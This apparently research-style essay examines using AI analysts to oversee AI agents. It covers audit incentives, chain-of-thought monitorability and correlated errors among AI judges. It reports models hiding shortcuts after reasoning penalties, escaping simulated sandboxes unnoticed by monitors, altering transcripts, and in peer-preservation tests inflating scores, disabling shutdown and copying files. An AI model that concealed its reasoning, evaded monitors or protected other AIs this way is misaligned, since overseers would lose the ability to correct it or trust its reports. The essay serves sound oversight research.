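In one example, raising the audit rate from 40% to 60% does not stop the violation, but it makes concealment worthwhile, and the chance of catching the agent falls from 36% to 6%. An overseer who took fewer detected violations to mean fewer violations would wrongly think the policy had succeeded. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen in general. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still commit violations conceal more, so the chance of catching them can fall and the harm each does to third parties can rise.

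If the penalty rises from 1 to 100, auditing just over 6% of runs is enough to make behaving the agent's best choice. But if concealment destroyed all the evidence, the agent would gain 0.6 from a concealed violation regardless of the penalty or how often the company audited. The company would have to make concealment harder or less rewarding, or reduce what the agent gains by violating instead of stopping, for example by giving credit for stopping.

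Keeping audits secret matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent can find out whether a run will be audited by giving up a tenth of what it would gain from a violation. Unless audits cover at least 90% of runs, it will find out, then behave when there is an audit and violate when there isn't. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent violates only when it knows there is no audit. In Gans and Holden's analysis of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the penalty was too small and the company had fixed its scoring method in advance.

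Audits should not follow the agent's own account too closely. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a rule of auditing the factors a model reports as most important to its answer. A model can avoid scrutiny of a factor under this rule by reporting that it was unimportant. The paper proposes giving every factor some chance of an audit, whatever the model reports. An AI analyst that looks only at what the system's summary points to has the same weakness as the original rule, even if it examines those things perfectly.

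Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, is less hopeful about large penalties. In his model, training makes better-rewarded behaviour more common, without agents having to calculate anything. Penalising detected cheating then favours concealed cheating wherever concealment reduces reward by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating still earns more reward than honest work. A larger penalty increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. It can eliminate concealed cheating only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work, and the developer cannot tell from the monitor's flags whether it does.

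The two models are compatible. Gans and Holden describe the conditions that rare, severe audits need in order to work, and Hochberg gives a reason why a developer may not know whether those conditions hold. Both favour rewarding an agent that stops or honestly reports that it cannot do the task. Hochberg also proposes comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that the developer never uses in training or in choosing between versions of the model. An AI analyst would suit this second role, since training would not have taught the system to evade it. Both monitors need calibration first, because the comparison depends on knowing how well each one detects cheating.

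### Where the analogy with AI is weak

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' tools fit systems in which one AI delegates work to others, because the agents hold private information and may have conflicting goals. The part about private information carries over easily, whatever an agent's goals.

The part about incentives is harder to apply to AI analysts. Gujarat's auditors wanted money, and the researchers knew it. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds as a person would. A developer trains an AI analyst rather than paying it, and the resulting tendencies may differ from the ones the developer rewarded.

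Crawford and Sobel's manager could interpret "high" correctly because she knew the agent's bias was 0.1. A real manager may not know whether her analyst leans towards approval or alarm, so she can't correct for its bias or choose a second analyst with the opposite bias. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, try to do without this knowledge. In one of their examples, a weak and possibly biased monitor chooses the rewards for a stronger agent. They show that the designer can limit which reward schedules the monitor may choose, so that even a biased monitor will pick one that makes the agent do what the human wants. But they assume the monitor can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, and that both AIs respond to rewards exactly as the theory predicts. I would not rely on either assumption for a current model.

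Collusion between AIs also differs from collusion in Tirole's model, where the agent has to bribe the supervisor, so the principal can outbid the agent or make payments riskier. Two copies of one model may favour the same outcome without payment or contact, which leaves the principal nothing to outbid. Acting on the lower of two numbers also fails if the copies exaggerate by the same amount, as they may if they respond alike. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits, and tests of whether coordination persists when the auditor disrupts communication between agents. Such tests will reveal coordination that comes from shared training, but cutting off communication won't stop it.

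Pricing experiments show that AI agents can reach a collusive result without being told to collude, and that the remedy depends on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of AI agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Veto power over prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. A single request to revise the price pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under every form of oversight they tried.

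Penalties also work differently on AI models than on human auditors. An auditor who loses his certificate loses income, and he can foresee this when he decides what to write. A penalty in training works by changing the model's future behaviour, and it may teach the model to avoid detection instead of misconduct. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an AI agent ranks its options, and that the agent may lose nothing by concealment if it uses the company's own resources. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats permission to act in future as another reward or sanction. Withdrawing permission also limits the damage an agent can do, even if the prospect of losing it never influenced the agent.

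The manager has one advantage over Gujarat's regulator, because she can test her analyst in ways that no audit firm would accept. She can run the same analyst on a thousand copies of the code, each with different planted faults, and erase its memory between runs. She can also replace the coding agent's true summary with a false one in half the copies to measure how much the analyst relies on the summary. But the results will mislead her if the analyst can tell planted faults from real ones and works harder when it recognises a test.

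## Evidence written by the system under review

Before the manager can test how much her analyst relies on the coding agent's summary, she has to decide what else the analyst will read. She has the agent's explanations of each change, the reasoning it wrote overnight and the log of its commands, which together may run to thousands of pages. Almost everything in them comes from the agent, so an analyst that has read them all will sound well informed but will still be relying on self-reports. It may find an admission that the agent left out of its summary, but if the agent wrongly concluded that refunds worked, the same mistake will appear throughout the material.

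Many real AI analysts use evidence written by the system under review. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, describes the typical arrangement as one leading AI model reviewing another's actions and the reasoning text the other model uses to plan them. AISI uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. That definition covers both evidence the system wrote and evidence it did not help write, and an overseer who wants to depend less on self-reports has to distinguish between the two.

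### How far the system controls each source

If the agent were trying to give a different impression of the same broken refunds, some sources would change a great deal and others hardly at all. The table lists the sources roughly from those the agent controls most to those it controls least.

| Source | What the system controls | Example from the billing software |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Every word | The agent reports that refunds work |
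| Written reasoning | Every word, though many models are bad at shaping it on request | The agent notes that a refund test keeps failing |
| Action log | Which actions it contains, and the file itself if the system can edit it | The agent's commands and the output of each |
| Records kept by separate machinery | The requests it sends, but not how the other machine records them | The payment provider's list of refunds |
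| Effects in the world | Only what it brings about | Money arriving in a customer's account |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Nothing it writes directly, though training shapes them | Signs inside the model that the refund code is broken |

Overseers can easily overrate the action log because it looks like a neutral record. It may accurately show that a refund test passed, but if the agent wrote the test, the result is only as informative as that test. Test results in the Bun rewrite were stronger evidence because the test suite existed before the agents started. The overseer also needs to know who can edit the log, since a log that the system can edit deserves little more trust than the system's own summary. Altered transcripts turned up in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. Even an unaltered transcript mixes the action log with the system's written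 reasoning.

It is hard to say whether activations count as evidence written by the system. A model doesn't produce them for a reader, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* shows that simple tools could usually recover the right answer from the activations of models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. But an overseer can't read activations without such a tool, so she has to trust the tool.

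A source that the system controls less isn't always more informative. The payment provider's list shows that a refund never went out, but not whether the agent had noticed. A system's written reasoning is often the only readable source on why it acted. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI that draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls this reasoning the most informative signal currently available for monitoring.

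### The diamond in the vault

Even the sources low in the table reach the overseer through some instrument, such as a bank's website or a camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's locks and defences. It learns to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. The owners would also approve of some sequences that end with the diamond gone, because the cameras would still show it on its stand.

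An AI that predicts the footage well probably has to keep track of whether something has interfered with the cameras, because interference changes what they show. So the AI may hold the information that the diamond is gone, even though nothing the owners can see shows it. The owners could train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can reward only answers they can check. The reporter might learn to pass on what the AI has worked out about the vault, or it might learn to give whatever answer the owners would reach from the footage. Whenever the owners know the truth, both produce the same answer and earn the same reward. They differ only when the footage misleads the owners, who then have no correct answer to train on.

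If the fake footage is perfect, an analyst confined to the same cameras as the owners can't outperform them. Say thieves empty 5% of vaults and leave perfect fake footage behind. However clever the analyst is, it should put the chance of theft at 5% for every vault, because full and empty vaults look identical on camera. If the fakes are imperfect, a clever analyst can do better. Suppose it spots a flaw, such as a shadow that never moves, in 60% of fakes and raises a false alarm over 1% of genuine footage. An alarm then raises the chance of theft to 76%, and no alarm lowers it to 2%.

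Such an analyst therefore helps the owners only to the extent that the footage contains something they missed. A good analyst could also tell them that the footage is not enough to settle the matter and that somebody should open the door, which may be more useful than reviewing the footage again.

The manager can be misled even when the agent is honest. Developers often test payment code against a stand-in for the real payment provider, so that no money moves. If the stand-in accepts every request, the refund tests pass, the log shows accepted refunds, and the agent truthfully reports both. An analyst that compares the tests, the log and the report will find that they agree, but only because all three depend on the stand-in. The manager would learn more by checking one real customer's bank statement.

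The reporter's training problem also applies to the analyst. A developer who rewards an analyst for verdicts that people endorse may get one that predicts what people will conclude from the evidence. In ordinary cases, nobody could distinguish it from an analyst that reports what it found. Christiano and colleagues chose an extreme case because they wanted a training method that would work even there, and real evidence is rarely so perfectly misleading. But the manager can't tell from the footage alone whether she is in the extreme case.

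### What written reasoning gives away

Written reasoning is a self-report that can contain more than the system would put in its summary. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, explains that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain some of its actual reasoning. On easier problems, the model could manage without the text but often writes out its reasoning anyway, though further training can change this tendency.

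Reasoning is faithful if it gives the real causes of the model's answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what they are looking for. The two are easy to confuse, but reasoning can be monitorable without being very faithful. For example, an agent's reasoning might omit most of what led to its code and still reveal that the agent skipped the refund test, which would be enough for the manager.

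*Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) measures the second property with three kinds of tests. The first kind changes the question, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning if the change affected the answer. The second uses problems that a model can solve only by particular methods, and checks whether the monitor can identify the method used. The third checks whether the monitor can detect something about the output, such as whether the model completed a secret side task. In practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable. In the experiments, a smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but cost more to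 run. A manager who values oversight could therefore choose a smaller model that reasons longer as her coding agent.

If the agent writes that it will skip the refund test, the manager can check the test, but if it doesn't, she needs to know how often such agents skip tests without saying so.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common over the run. An AI analyst that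 searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the model was probably taking more of them.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it to make any production model. There is still fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning.

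Suppose a model takes shortcuts in a fifth of its runs and never mentions one it didn't take. If the share of shortcuts it leaves unmentioned rises from 11.2% to 36.4%, the chance that a run contains a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none rises from 2.7% to 8.3%. An analyst calibrated on the earlier model would keep giving the overseer the lower figure. But the model at the end of Google's run still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so an analyst that ignored the reasoning would miss a great deal. Google offers the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

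### Which sources may degrade

Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. They regard each as uncertain, but expect oversight as a whole to degrade unless developers act. They consider written reasoning the best current source of evidence, but one under significant pressure. They treat monitoring actions alone as a minimum, sufficient only when a harmful action is plainly incriminating. Today's systems store memories and message each other in readable text, but future ones may use formats that people can't read. The experts considered tools for reading activations promising but too immature to fill the gap. Many also hoped that models could be trained to be more forthcoming, though they disagreed about whether such training would carry over from tests to real use.

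AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, repeats the warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and adds that the limits of many techniques are still poorly understood. On the same day, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models before their release. They found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

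The most striking of these results is how much a model can work out without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models AISI tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Rebuilding billing software takes far longer than 40 minutes, so the manager's agent would still have to write a great deal. But a programmer might take ten seconds to decide to leave out a refund test, and a model doesn't need to write that decision down.

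Monitoring actions has had mixed results. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach) under a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. A newer model that AISI did not identify escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

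Ordinary progress can make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning, even if developers aren't trying to hide anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more unwritten reasoning if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

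Outsiders have to rely on developers to learn that a model is doing less of its reasoning in readable text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe this is true of Astra, and that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that independent evaluators verify how much step-by-step computation each company's most capable models can do without producing readable text. The evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, provided the employees had a way to report false answers. An overseer would then depend less on the developer's self-report when deciding how far to trust the model's self-reports.

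Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor that the model could learn to satisfy. Monitorability improved in all three test models, which had reasoning that researchers had made harder to monitor. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly even when both are wrong. An agent that wrongly concludes in its reasoning that refunds work, and then reports that they work, would do well on this measure.

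### Whether a long false record gives itself away

A more optimistic reader might object that the system is limited in how it can lie even when it controls the evidence. If the agent falsely reports that refunds work, its reasoning, commands and test results from the whole night must all fit that claim. The analyst can compare thousands of pages without getting tired and needs to find only one contradiction.

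This argument is stronger when the record is long. If the false claim forces the agent to make 100 others, each with a 2% chance of clashing with something the analyst can check, the chance of at least one clash is 87%. With only 10 such claims, it is 18%.

Experiments also give it some support. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports tests in which models had to solve problems under a restriction, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to such restrictions 2.7% of the time in its written reasoning and 61.9% in its final answers. Control was weaker on harder problems and when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI concluded in March 2026 that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. In AISI's December tests, recent models were better at leaving specified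 content out of their reasoning, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning that followed also made misbehaviour easier to detect, although this additional evidence was itself a self-report.

These tests measure whether models can follow an explicit instruction about their reasoning, and AISI has no figures on how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use. The ability also varies considerably between models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. The effect of further training is also unclear. In the March experiments, models with more reinforcement learning had less control, whereas OpenAI found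 in November that reinforcement learning can increase it. The difference may depend on what the training rewards, but I have seen no experiment that settles this.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the system has to tell a long story. A model that takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it has no story to keep consistent, and this behaviour became more common in Google's run. Many false reports are also short, like the "Done" in Yang and colleagues' example of an upload to the wrong copy of a project.

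Contradictions are harder to interpret than the argument implies, because honest records contain them too. If 1% of the claims in an honest record are wrong, 63% of honest records with 100 claims will contain at least one error. Adding the 2% from the earlier example raises the figure to 95% for false records, which is too small a difference for a single contradiction to show much. The analyst would have to compare the number of contradictions with what is normal for honest work. It would also have to read the whole record, which the reviewers that Smyth and colleagues tested often failed to do.

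What the analyst compares the record with also matters. The agent writes both its summary and its reasoning, so it can make them agree, but the payment provider's list will match only if the refunds go through. Even one such outside source makes a long false record much riskier for the agent. If the agent sincerely but wrongly concluded that refunds work, its record will be consistent without trying, so the outside source may be the only way for the analyst to discover the mistake.

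## Shared errors and shared loyalties

Even if the analyst gets the payment provider's list, which the coding agent did not write, it could still make the agent's mistake, for example by taking a status of "accepted" as proof that the customer received the money. It could also read the list correctly but play down the missing refunds as a minor issue.

An independent analyst makes errors on different cases from the system and does not tend to favour it. An analyst can have one of these properties without the other. A rival developer's model may judge the agent as strictly as anyone else but still misread "accepted", because it and the agent learned about payments from the same public documentation. A model with different weaknesses may spot the problem but still judge the agent leniently.

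### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most cases simply because both are usually right, so their rate of agreement reveals little about whether they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of the two models, and count them as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be:

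expected = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂)

Error consistency, *k*, is the agreement beyond this as a share of the most there could be:

*k* = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same cases. Goel and colleagues illustrate the need for the correction with pairs of models that are 90% and 50% accurate. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 cases, using invented numbers of shared mistakes.

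| Accuracy of each model | Cases both get wrong | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 90 | 98% | 82% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 450 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

If the agent and the manager's analyst were the models with 50 shared mistakes, the analyst would be right on 90% of all cases but on only half of the cases the agent gets wrong, which are the cases where the manager needs its help.

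Goel and colleagues refine error consistency in two ways. Their measure, CAPA, counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer. If two models fail on the same half of a set of four-option questions but never choose the same wrong option, their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.25. CAPA seems the better guide for an overseer, who would notice all of these mistakes by comparing the two models' answers.

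With this measure, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues independently found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors, but more accurate models still did so after allowing for both factors.

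Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) were right about two-thirds of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

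Some of this overlap may come from wrong official answers in the tests. Every good model will be marked wrong in the same way on those questions, which make up more of the remaining errors as models improve. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the official answers and found that the correlation barely changed, but they tested only the weaker judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of cases. A few wrong official answers could matter much more for models that are wrong on only 8% of cases. The trend towards similar errors is well supported, but the exact figures for the best models are less certain.

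*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters who had never influenced each other would have somewhat correlated errors.

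Shared errors can make an AI judge appear to favour some models even when it has no preference among them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern and attribute it to judges marking a wrong answer as right when they would have given that answer themselves.

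### Recognition, taste and protection

A model might favour its own work because it recognises the author, because the work has features it would rate highly in anyone's writing, or because it is trying to protect the author from some consequence. These causes need different remedies, since removing the author's name helps only if the model relies on the name, and hiding the consequences helps only if the model responds to them.

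Research on recognition goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this ability was linked to a preference for it. Later work questioned how much of such preference is bias, since a weak judge may choose its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

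*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a study that compared models' rankings of their own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and ranked answers from other models by the same developer about as favourably as its own. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and the effect shrank slightly when the researchers revealed the names. This points to shared taste, though a model could also recognise its own style without seeing a name.

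*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to separate the two by asking each judge whether it had written each output. Self-preference was strongest for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own. However, a judge might claim the outputs it likes, in which case the preference would explain the recognition.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having models judge selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Labels may have more influence here than in the medical study because the task had no right answer and the judge had little else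 to go on.

Models can also judge their own actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action either in a new conversation or immediately after taking it in the same conversation. In one test, a judge in a new conversation would rate a working code change above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model had just written the code and rated it in the same response, mostly because it gave broken code higher ratings. In another setting, models were five times more likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction planted in the project. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

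Because the action was identical in both conditions, its quality and style can't explain the change. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when a different model had written the code. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that these models were scheming to protect themselves, and warn that a failure can look like collusion without involving any plan. Their result also means that if the manager tests her analyst on faults planted by a programmer, she will overestimate how reliably it reviews code it wrote earlier in the same conversation.

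Experiments on "peer-preservation" come closest to testing whether one AI would intentionally protect another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models jobs such as scoring another AI's work, under a policy that any AI scoring below a threshold would be shut down. They designed the work to score below that threshold. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its score, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its files to another server or behaving honestly only when monitored. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention preserving the other AI (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

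The models protected the other AI more when company records described it as a cooperative colleague. Its work was bad in both cases, so liking its work cannot explain the difference. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same trend in most scenarios. It then replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the four models tested protected the human about as much. This is evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which agents shared out points. The agents favoured whichever group they had watched their own group favour.

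Protectiveness towards colleagues in general would be just as bad for the manager, but she may be able to avoid triggering it by not telling the analyst that she will replace the coding agent if the review goes badly, and by not giving it a history of the agent's helpfulness. This may not work in a long investigation, because the analyst could infer both from the records it reads.

Failing to report another AI's misconduct is harder to interpret. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested agents working alongside one that cheated. The two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling the agents to expect an auditor made little difference. An agent may keep quiet out of loyalty or because it thinks a report should cover only its own task, and the experiment can't distinguish between these motives.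 Still, an overseer choosing an analyst can use a difference this large between models, whatever its cause.

### An analyst from another developer

To avoid the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, the manager can give the code to the analyst in a new conversation, which takes almost no effort. She needs a different model to avoid a model's preference for its own style, and one from a different developer if that preference extends to the whole model family. It does not always extend that far. In a check reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen judges gained no advantage from reading text by another Qwen model. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, still consider it an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. Using a rival's model is therefore a sensible precaution against favouritism,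 though it may not help against the protectiveness that models also show towards people.

It does less about shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

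In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activations. If two checkers each accepted 20% of false claims, both would accept 9.8% of them at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. Halving one checker's error rate while keeping the higher correlation would reduce the figure to 6.3%. In the tests, mixing families reduced shared errors by even less than calculated, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading activations, shared errors rose slightly.

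In other comparisons, too, a change of developer made little difference. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different developers.

One likely reason is that rival developers train on overlapping data, including much of the same public text, and use similar methods afterwards. Models from different companies can also be more closely related than their names suggest. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A model trained on different data might make more independent errors, but none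 of these studies tested this by training two equally able models on separate data. Such a model would also be expensive to build, and avoiding the text everyone else uses could make it less accurate.

Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation between errors much more. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the leading models' errors and those of the small open-weight models was only 0.07. Applying the formula to their average error rates roughly indicates how useful each would be as an analyst. The table assumes that a leading model judges 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong.

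| Analyst | Mistakes caught, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, if its errors were independent | 74 | 74 |
| Another leading model, with the measured correlation | 32 | 32 |
| Small open-weight model, with the measured correlation | 44 | 304 |

The small model would catch more of the leading model's mistakes, but only by disagreeing with it in about a third of all cases. The manager may prefer the small model if she can settle each disagreement quickly, but probably not if each one takes a programmer an afternoon.

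An overseer can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share a mistake. Under the conditions the researchers tested, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. It cannot find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. For the manager's refunds, the check would expose two models that agree with whatever they are asked, but not two models that both misunderstand "accepted".

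### Several analysts and a vote

If one analyst shares some of the agent's errors, the manager could ask nine and go with the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula converts *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

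*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated vote counting barely helped. Adding copies of one model would help even less. In an estimation task in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), repeated answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

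Overseers can get more from a panel by investigating whenever any judge dissents. In Kohli's main test, the majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, but all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them. An overseer who looked into every split vote would have had a chance to correct the other 251 errors, but would have had to examine 681 items. The test used questions on which people often disagree, so a panel reviewing code might split less often.

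Knowing how often pairs of a panel's members fail together is not enough to calculate how often the whole panel will fail. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. A vote can't produce the right answer to a problem that every member gets wrong, but if the members give different wrong answers, the overseer at least learns that something is wrong.

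A panel also loses some of its value if its members see each other's verdicts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4% of the time when it consisted of other AIs. The effect is small, and the manager can avoid it by collecting every verdict before sharing any.

### Rules borrowed from human institutions

Regulators have long dealt with inspectors who grow too close to the companies they inspect, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests several ways to adapt regulators' methods to AI. Some agencies rotate staff because inspectors who spend years with one company can come to see things its way. The nearest equivalent for an AI analyst is to start each review with no memory of the last, which limits any attachment to a particular agent. But a fresh copy of the same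 model has the same blind spots, so rotating between different models works better.

Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. A developer could similarly reward the first agent that reports a joint violation and hands over the logs, which might discourage agents from deliberately protecting each other. This would not help when two models make the same mistake, because neither has a violation to report. Sanctions are harder to apply because a developer can alter a model slightly and release it under a new name, so a track record may not describe the model the overseer is using.

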